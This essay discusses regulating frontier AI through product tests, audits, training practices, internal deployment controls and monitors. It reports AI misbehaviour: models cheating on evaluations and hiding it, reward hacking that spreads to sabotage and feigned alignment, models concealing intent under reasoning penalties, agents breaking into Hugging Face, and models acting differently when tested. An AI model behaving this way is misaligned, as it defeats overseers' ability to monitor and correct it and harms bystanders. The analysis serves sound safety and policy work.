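| Astra tried to get round a warning or block in 19% of runs, against 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol | The model without its wider safeguards | Variant |
| Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning | A setting that OpenAI has no plans to offer | Variant |
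| Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs | A near-final version | Variant |
| A monitor raised 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks | A simulation of OpenAI's staff using Astra for coding | Company, mainly |
| OpenAI encrypts checkpoints and restricts early internal use | No model | Company |

A customer who reads only the headline numbers may assume that a result for a model variant applies to the service. OpenAI explains in the relevant sections that it ran many of its tests without the safeguards used in production, to measure the model's own behaviour. It also warns that the simulation of staff coding mainly indicates internal risk, because outside customers use the model differently.

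The facts about the company are process facts, and printing them in a system card doesn't turn them into product attributes. If a car's window sticker said that the factory had good fire doors, the sticker would be part of the car but the doors would not.

Cards can also change while the models they describe stay the same. OpenAI revised Astra's card on 9, 22 and 29 September. One revision corrected the scores on HealthBench, a public test of answers to medical questions, because the original evaluation had a configuration error. A hospital comparing models during the 19 days before the correction would have seen the wrong scores.

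### Which results a buyer can repeat

HealthBench is among the easier results to check, because the questions are public and a customer can run them on the model being sold. OpenAI also publishes its adjustment for long answers. On the professional version of the test, each 500 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 1.47 points. Astra's raw score was 68.2, with an average answer of 3,185 characters, so the penalty is 1,185/500 × 1.47, or about 3.5 points, which gives the published score of 64.7. A hospital with some technical staff could rerun the whole test and compare the results.

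A test is harder to repeat when the behaviour it measures is rare. If Astra oversteps clear limits in 0.4 per cent of runs, a customer would need about 750 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to estimate the rate. Runs can also be long. In a later AISI test on a simulated company network, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solution, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A bank could afford that, but it would need AISI's simulated network, and it couldn't buy the model with its safeguards off.

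Buying an AI product does not let the customer examine an earlier checkpoint or a decision to stop training. Claims about these are credence claims, which the customer has to take on trust.

Even a result that a buyer can repeat may not measure what it appears to. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, for instance by exploiting the test instead of solving the task. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. A high score may therefore reflect a weakness in the test. Checking this requires reading the records of what the model did, and published cards seldom include more than a few excerpts.

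### Outside auditors and reproducible claims

Several outside organisations already test models, usually on terms the developer has agreed to. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it unusually good access, including to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on tests of Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 cyber challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Findings published under these arrangements can still be right, but a buyer can infer very little from testers' silence if the developer can veto publication.

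Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more is not enough to solve this, because some details, such as exactly how a company protects its weights, should stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. The auditors they propose would set their own measures instead of confirming the company's. They would also disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the companies. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer hold, because a change to the model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days. Crash ratings don't need to lapse in this way, because a manufacturer cannot quickly rebuild a car it has sold.

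More outside testing also means that more people handle dangerous variants. The July incident happened at a government institute with considerable experience, and by 1 October AISI had reported changes to the security of its evaluations and said more work remained. This risk is a reason to certify auditors and inspect their laboratories, but a weak reason to leave testing to the developers, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's own evaluations had also led to break-ins at other organisations.

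Auditing replaces trust in the developer with trust in the auditor. Scientists can instead publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that high-stakes AI safety claims are harder to check this way than routine results. Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition benchmark, but not the tests behind a claim that a model poses little risk of helping to make weapons. The paper calls this an "evidential inversion".

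Their remedy depends on how dangerous the test materials are. If releasing them does no harm, researchers should publish the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version. If release would be risky, a confidential panel or approved auditors should examine them. If that is also impossible, researchers may mention the result but may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. AISI's simulations of Astra would probably go to the panel.

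NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, can impose these conditions only on papers submitted to it. A developer can ignore them when it publishes a system card on its own website. Publishing the questions can also spoil a test, because a developer might train its next model on them, deliberately or not. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data. The confidential panel partly solves this, but the public has to trust the panel.

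### When testers and buyers have different versions

Developers sometimes object that outside tests are unfair because the tested version isn't the one customers get. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber assistance.

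This is a good reply as far as ordinary customers are concerned. AISI stressed that it had disabled the safeguards, that the network had no security staff to respond, and that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended. But the version without safeguards matters to anyone worried about theft, a successful jailbreak or the developer's own use of the model. Vetted customers with relaxed filters also get a version between that one and the public one. Even a test without safeguards does not show the worst a model could do, since AISI thought that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results.

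The difference between versions varies by model. In OpenAI's workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8 per cent of tasks without the default instructions on when to ask for the user's approval, and in 8.0 per cent with them. For Astra the rates were 3.4 and 3.0 per cent. A customer who saw only the rates without the instructions would think Astra was 15 percentage points better, but the difference between the versions on sale was 5 points. Testing both versions and publishing both results, as OpenAI did here, would address the objection.

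Testers and buyers can also see different behaviour from the same version of a model. Testers see only its responses to the requests they send, and the model may respond differently if those requests look like a test. Similarly, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully reduced pollution only while the test was running. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but a model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

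Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with the near-final Astra. Astra's false-label rate was 0.17 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the Sol figure comes from only 100 runs. But Astra's written reasoning included statements that it might be under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model being well behaved.

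## Training choices that shape the shipped model

A model may suspect that it is being tested, as Astra often did in Apollo's tests, so a government may prefer to regulate how the developer trains it. Trade lawyers would call the regulated training steps product-related processes and production methods (PPMs), like the heat treatment of steel for bridge cables.

Four training practices take place before a model is sold and appear to shape what the buyer gets. A developer can leave dangerous text out of the training data, train the model towards a written statement of values, repair training exercises that reward cheating, or keep the systems that grade a model from seeing its written reasoning. The evidence that these practices shape the shipped model is much better for some than for others.

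### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, and further training can bring it out again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would be harder to corrupt through further training.

The filter had two stages. The first searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents containing two or more of these terms went to the second stage, a small classifier that judged their subject. The search alone cleared more than 91 per cent of the pre-training documents, so the classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training itself.

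The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from all the data and the others from filtered versions. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the pre-training set and 9.36 per cent of a smaller set for the final phase. When the classifier was used in the final phase, the share dropped from the smaller set fell to 4.96 per cent, so the classifier had judged nearly half of the flagged documents harmless. Every model had the same design and amount of training, which makes this close to the comparison the trace test requires.

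The researchers measured the effect with a public biology quiz that is harmless but serves as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone and, in a second version, scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

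The researchers also attacked the models by training them further on 305 million tokens (pieces of words) of text on the forbidden topics. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by post-training methods. But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips, so a well-funded attacker could do far more.

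Filtering also failed when a request included a passage with the answer in it, because the filtered models could use the passage much as the unfiltered one did. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this problem, but no defence tested withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

Later work has made the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on data filtered to remove medicine, their stand-in for an unwanted topic, and regularly interrupted training to push the weights away from that topic. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, a billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much extra medical training as one trained on filtered data alone. Both projects used models far smaller than those on sale, and a frontier model may be able to infer some of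 the missing facts from what it has learned.

Other researchers have tried to avoid discarding so much harmless text. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine knowledge of a topic to a reserved part of the model. After training, the developer sets the weights in that part to zero, which removes most of what the model knew about the topic and leaves its other knowledge mostly intact.

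Filtering training data clearly passes the trace test. Filtered and unfiltered models differ greatly on questions about dangerous biology but little on most others, and the gap is also narrow when the customer supplies the facts. The harm that filtering prevents arises when the model is used.

As with refusals, a customer of a hosted model can't tell what caused a failed answer. A buyer of the weights could find out more by training the model further. When O'Brien and colleagues further trained their models on harmless encyclopedia text, the models built on filtered data still lacked the removed knowledge, while the scrambling technique soon stopped working. Documents help less, because by the time of the study several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

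On the split test, filtering has looked like early forking, which requires a second training run. With the reserved-part method, a developer could instead train one model, then sell the complete version in one country and the version with the zeroed part in another. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest an even cheaper option, which is to filter the data for everyone and give trusted users a database of the missing facts. This relies on the model's ability to use supplied passages, which is a weakness when the weights are public.

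### Training towards a written statement of values

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents affect a model only through post-training. People or AI systems may write and rate example answers according to the document, or the developer may train the model to recall the relevant passages and reason about them before answering.

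In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo tried the second method on a narrow document prohibiting scheming, which means pursuing goals the developers did not intend while hiding it. They trained versions of two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, to read and reason about the document before acting. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, the rate of covert actions across a range of test situations, such as secretly withholding relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

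Training a model to follow the document passes the trace test, but the document alone does not, because a developer could publish an admirable one and make only a half-hearted effort to train its model to follow it. A law requiring publication would give buyers something to read, like a system card, whereas a law requiring the training would affect the model's behaviour. Most of the harm from poor training would arise when people use the model, though a model that deceives the company's own staff can do damage before any sale.

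In principle, a buyer with OpenAI's test situations could detect a difference this large in an afternoon, provided that the model behaved in the tests as it does in actual use. A model with a 13 per cent rate of covert actions would complete 22 test runs without one less than 5 per cent of the time, while a model with a 0.4 per cent rate would do so about 92 per cent of the time.

That proviso is doubtful. OpenAI warned that the results might partly reflect the models' growing ability to recognise a test, and that rare but serious failures remained. A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing system rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to run to the right. On the training levels it behaved just like a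 system that had learned to seek the coin, and the difference would show only on a level with the coin somewhere else. Likewise, a model that has absorbed the statement and one that has learned what earns a good score may give the same answers until a customer's task offers a chance to score well by breaking the rules.

A company can split this practice by market as easily as refusal training.

### Repairing exercises that reward cheating

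Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a simple program or another AI system. The task, the grader and the tools the model uses form an environment. A developer may use a great many environments, and some contain loopholes. For example, if the grader only checks whether a program ended with the signal for success, the model can write one that sends the signal and does nothing else. Engineers call exploiting such loopholes reward hacking.

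Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat on coding tasks can affect a model's behaviour far more widely than a customer might expect. They used extra documents or instructions to tell a pre-trained model about ways to cheat, then trained it on production coding environments at Anthropic that they knew could be exploited. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the training had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

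The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style requests. It behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own with software tools. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise also helped. The model cheated as before, but the bad behaviour largely stopped spreading.

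Two training runs could therefore contain the same environments and the same amount of cheating, differ only in a line of instructions, and produce very different models. Someone who looked only at the training scores would not see why. The researchers chose exploitable environments and told the model about the tricks, so the experiment shows that such spreading can happen but doesn't measure how often it does in models on sale.

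OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to avoid rewarding hacks, use AI agents and human reviewers to clean the training data, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit their environment. They also advise developers to track whether a model recognises tests, and to set levels at which such recognition blocks further progress.

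Clean training environments pass the trace test if Anthropic's finding holds for commercial models. Their result on the harm test is mixed, because a model that has learned to cheat may damage a customer's systems but may also attack something during training. The guidelines followed the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Customers can easily miss the difference because most of them try out a model by chatting with it, and Anthropic's model was at its best in chat. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic has since argued, in a paper of 13 November 2026, that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model may answer the first question properly and go wrong after the user has gradually changed the context.

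The split test is easy to apply here because a second version without the practice would need its own reinforcement learning, and hardly any customer would prefer a model that had learned to cheat. In the earlier formula, S is large and R and L are close to zero, so a developer would sell the model trained with the practice everywhere.

### Keeping graders away from the model's reasoning

The reasoning that models write before they answer is useful for catching cheating. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a frontier model it was training. *CoT Monitoring*, the paper on that work, reports that this monitor detected reward hacking much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. Models often openly stated their plans to cheat, sometimes with the words "Let's hack".

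OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating may improve performance in the short run, but most of the cheating continues and the model learns to hide its intention. OpenAI therefore advised against strong training pressure on the reasoning. Its September 2026 guidelines apply this advice to the grader, which should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader that sees it may reward reasoning that merely looks good, even if nobody meant to train the reasoning.

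This rule protects monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI measures it during training and again before deployment.

Monitorability is an unusual selling point because developers of hosted models often hide the reasoning from customers or replace it with a summary. Suppose, hypothetically, that two hosted models each cheat in 20 of every 1,000 tasks, and the provider reads the reasoning and stops any task where it sees cheating. It catches 16 of the 20 cases in the first model, whose graders never saw the reasoning during training, but only 4 in the second, whose graders did.

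| Per 1,000 tasks | Graders never saw the reasoning | Graders saw the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with cheating | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks the provider stops | 16 | 4 |
| Undetected cheating | 4 | 16 |

Keeping a model's reasoning hidden from graders passes the trace test, because customers of the two models get different results in 12 tasks out of 1,000. But the model whose graders saw the reasoning interrupts less, so it may look better to customers. A developer that let graders see the reasoning could therefore gain sales while making its model harder to supervise.

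If the provider reads the model's reasoning only for its records and doesn't use it to stop anything, the training affects the product only through the answers. No published figure gives the size of that effect for a model on sale. If the weights are published, the buyer also gets the raw reasoning, so the training affects the product directly. The harm may arise in use or inside the company.

A mistake at Anthropic shows how hard the practice is to check. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the model's reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error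 had already exposed a smaller amount of reasoning in Opus 4.6. Anthropic had full access to these models and their training records, yet the models' behaviour evidently did not reveal the error. The effect may have been too small to matter, but customers had no way to learn about the error until Anthropic disclosed it.

Outsiders can test some related properties. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes more than 14,000 tasks that require a model to shape its reasoning, for instance by answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". A model that can't do this on request is presumably less able to disguise its plans. Success rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced this control more than tenfold. A low score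 is reassuring, but outsiders can't tell from it whether graders saw the model's reasoning during training.

OpenAI has also released test data and code for monitorability so that other developers can report it, and has added results to the system cards of several older models. Some of the tests still rely on private data. Under Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file their reports on monitorability with the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The article covers a dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text than earlier models. Customers don't have the reasoning text, so they can take part in the dispute only through documents and regulators.

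Splitting this practice by market would make little sense, because the two versions of the model would need separate reinforcement learning and the unmonitorable one would endanger the company that ran it.

### What medicine regulators did about the same problem

Scharpf wrote of services that "the process is the product", and drug regulators long used the same phrase for biological medicines. Chemists can fully determine the structure of a simple drug such as aspirin, so a company that wants to sell a generic copy shows that it contains the same molecule and that the body absorbs it in the same way. Vaccines and protein drugs are made by living cells. One batch contains many slightly different versions of a large molecule, and a change in the cells or the temperature can alter the mixture in ways that older laboratory methods could not detect.

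American law therefore licensed the place of manufacture as well as the product. From 1902, producers of vaccines and serums needed a licence for their premises, and a company that moved its plant or changed its method might have to repeat clinical trials to prove it was still making the same medicine.

The FDA relaxed this view in 1996, when better instruments made it possible to describe many proteins in detail. Its comparability guidance let a manufacturer change its process if it could show that the products made before and after the change were comparable. The manufacturer starts with laboratory tests and goes on to studies in animals or people only if doubts remain. The FDA also abolished the separate licence for premises in the 1990s. In 2004, an international guideline extended the comparability approach to Europe and Japan.

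Biosimilars, which are near copies of a biological medicine made by a different company, went further. That company uses its own cells and usually knows little of the original maker's methods. The European Union approved the first biosimilar, a growth hormone, in 2006. The United States created a legal route in 2010 and approved its first in 2015. Applicants must show that their version is highly similar to the original, with no clinically meaningful differences. In October 2025 the FDA proposed to stop asking many applicants for a large trial of effectiveness, on the ground that laboratory comparison is usually more sensitive. Regulators still inspect the plants and approve changes to the process, but the process no longer defines the medicine.

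The relaxation had drawbacks. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a drug for anaemia, replaced a stabilising ingredient in the version it sold outside the United States. Over the following years, a small number of kidney patients developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and their own natural hormone, and their bodies stopped producing red blood cells. Researchers still dispute the exact mechanism. Ordinary quality tests did not predict the reaction because it was rare and developed in patients over many months.

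An AI regulator might copy the comparability approach. A developer that changed its training method would have to show that the new model matched the old one on measures such as covert actions and monitorability, but could otherwise train as it liked. In some respects this would be easier than for medicines. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so quality doesn't vary between batches. Tests are easy to repeat and harm no patients. A developer can also train small models with and without a practice to see its effect, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

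The comparison with medicines fails because tests can establish less about a model. Unlike a protein, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Regulators also know roughly which properties of a medicine matter, because it has a few approved uses at known doses, but users can ask a general model anything. Finally, two proteins with nearly the same structure usually act alike in the body, but nobody can yet infer from two models' weights that they will behave alike on untested requests.

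AI regulators are therefore in about the same position as medicines regulators before the 1990s. But medicines regulators had always had access to the production process, through licences and inspections, and could relax their oversight once the tests improved. For AI, governments would have to build that access while the tests are still poor.

### Which practices are product-related

All four practices are product-related PPMs under the trace test, though the evidence is direct for data filtering and only suggestive for the rule on graders. The table's last column gives an estimate of how far a test of the finished model could replace a rule about the training step.

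| Practice | Evidence of a trace | Where the harm arises | Can a buyer check it? | Would a company split it by market? | Could a test replace the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Strong, in small models trained for the comparison | Use | Partly, with the weights | Cheaply, if it can confine or restore the knowledge | Largely |
| Training towards stated values | Strong, in test situations | Mostly use | Partly, with the right test situations | Yes | Partly |
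| Repairing environments | Good, under conditions that invited cheating | Use and production | Rarely | No | Only weakly |
| Keeping graders from the reasoning | Indirect | Use and production | No, for hosted models | No | Hardly |

Where the tests are good, a government need not regulate the process. It could require that a published model still fail a set of questions on dangerous biology after 10,000 steps of further training. Developers could meet the standard by filtering, by Glarou and Jaggi's method or by some technique not yet invented. This would be a product rule, like a limit on exhaust fumes, which doesn't tell the car maker how to build the engine. The rule would still need care, because attackers who supply the model with the missing facts would get round it.

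A rule on graders has no such substitute yet. If a law only required good behaviour in tests, a developer could meet it by training the model until its reasoning looked innocent, which would destroy the evidence that monitors depend on. The law would therefore have to name the training step, and somebody would have to inspect it. Better tests of monitorability could move this practice up the table, and the other practices could move down if models get better at recognising tests.

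Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes what an inspector should look for. It lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence, including that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. This claim is about the training process, so someone who sees only the finished model can't confirm it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements that open its development process to Apollo, METR and two other organisations, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, they can see checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to the staff who did the work. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company and publish two reports, one on training incentives. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information but may not suppress a finding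 because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a finding based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers could at least learn that part of the process remained hidden.

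## Models that are sold and also used inside the company

Developers now use models that they also sell to do much of the work of making a model, such as writing code and grading answers. A lathe maker is in a similar position if it cuts the parts for its next lathe on a lathe it already sells. If the screw that guides the cutting tool has an error in its thread, the lathe copies the error into the screws it cuts, including the one that will guide the new lathe. For a frontier developer, unlike for Scharpf's two firms, rules about the tool and rules about the factory apply to the same company, and often to the same file of weights.

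### Staff get the model first

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Pistillo (2025), reports that OpenAI's employees had access to GPT-4 six months before the public did. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while training it. METR estimated that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best models on sale. A company may also never release a model and only use it internally, to draft contracts, handle personnel questions or run experiments.

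Some companies use their models internally to help develop models in the same family. Google DeepMind built a coding agent, AlphaEvolve, on its Gemini models. The company says the agent made Google's data centres, chip designs and the training of Gemini more efficient.

Companies can control internal use through permissions, monitoring, limits on autonomous work, and a review before staff get the model.

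Permissions set what the model can access. A customer's coding assistant can read the customer's files, but an agent doing AI research may need the developer's own code, its chips and even details of the systems that monitor the agent. After early evidence on 7 August 2026 suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI allowed it to run only in research environments with higher security, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026).

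Anthropic has published figures on its monitoring. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

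People could not do the first check themselves, since a billion decisions a month at ten seconds each would occupy more than 11,000 people working eight hours every day. But the block rate is weak evidence of the monitor's quality, because it would be low whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed most bad actions.

Limits on autonomous work determine which steps need a person. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic reports that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area it has measured. Both statements are descriptions of current practice, not promises, and a company can change its practice without telling anyone.

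A review before internal release works like a review before sale, except that the company's own staff and systems are exposed first. Signatories to Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to develop or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so the commitment covers more than sales.

All four controls are process rules, even though they restrict something that customers can buy. They resemble a speed limit on a car maker's test track, which governs the company's drivers but doesn't change how fast a customer's car can go, even if the cars are identical. Similarly, if a developer stopped monitoring its staff's agents, customers would still get the same distribution of responses. Monitoring customers' accounts is a product attribute because it could change what an account receives. Using the same software on the company's own agents changes nothing for a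 buyer of the current version.

Buyers can't check these controls, and a company can't vary them by the buyer's market. It could still apply them in one office and not another, which matters for laws that depend on where staff are located.

### How much of the work the models do

Internal controls matter more when models do more of the company's work. Most of the published figures on how much work they do come from the two companies that discuss it most, and each measured its own use.

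Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26 per cent of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index by examining its own work records, including Slack messages.

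OpenAI measures its use of agents by running time. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. At eight hours per workday, that is 24.8 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for every researcher at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reasonably interprets this as a measure of how much work people hand to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace.

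| Company's own figure | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates productivity |
| The median of 130 research staff estimated 4 times the output with Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower |
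| Claude beat the researcher's choice of next step 64% of the time | Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour |
| OpenAI has an "automated research intern" | People intervened in over half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours |

The Anthropic figures in the table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The company also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by a factor of about 3 in May 2025, and Mythos Preview by a factor of about 52 in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4. This is the firmest of the results because the goal and the correctness checks were fixed in advance, but for the same reason it is the weakest evidence of how well models choose what to work on, where Anthropic says large gaps remain.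 OpenAI likewise found that high-level planning was a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems with its sample and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked a large speed-up before full automation, so not all of its criticism points towards a lower estimate.

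Outsiders agree that AI's role in AI research is growing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. The exact extent of that role may become easier to check, because Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

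### The break-ins of 2026

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents isolated from one another. The agents also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged in early September that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

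Hugging Face and the wiki were harmed as bystanders, not through anything they may have bought from OpenAI. Under the harm test, these are harms of production, like smoke from a steel mill, although an agent's victims can be anywhere with an internet connection. As in the British institute's tests that month, a rule covering only models for sale would not have protected the victims.

OpenAI responded by changing its process, without altering any model that customers were already using. On 20 July it shut down the service that runs its isolated software environments for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed sooner under stronger controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for experiments with Astra-class models went to testing the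 new safety and security measures.

OpenAI measured a side effect of the 7 August restrictions. In the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while that used by other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

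Arguably the control worked, since OpenAI moved work from a dangerous model to less dangerous ones. But a government that restricted one model to slow research would slow it very little. Somebody also has to decide how to use the freed chips. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing for safety work, by a measure it calls imperfect.

### Passing a flaw to the next model

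The controls described so far do not change the current product, but a fault in a model used inside the company can still reach the next product, most directly through code. If a model writes a faulty line in a training program and nobody notices, its successor may learn from the wrong data. Anthropic has Claude review each proposed change before it enters the codebase. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. A reviewer from the same family as the model that wrote the code may also share some of its blind spots.

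A model can also write the text that its successor learns from, or judge which of the successor's answers deserve a reward. Developers also use distillation on their own models, training a smaller one on a larger one's answers. One would expect an inspector to find any problem by reading the text. Experiments published in 2025 by Cloud and colleagues showed that reading may not be enough. They called the effect subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

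1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love some animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that the student reliably picked up the teacher's preference in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), later studies found that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student.

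Researchers disagree about the mechanism. One proposal is that raising the probability of a word such as "owl" in a model also raises the probability of certain unrelated words or numbers, which then appear more often in the teacher's output. Another is that the effect comes from the rare points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different digits.

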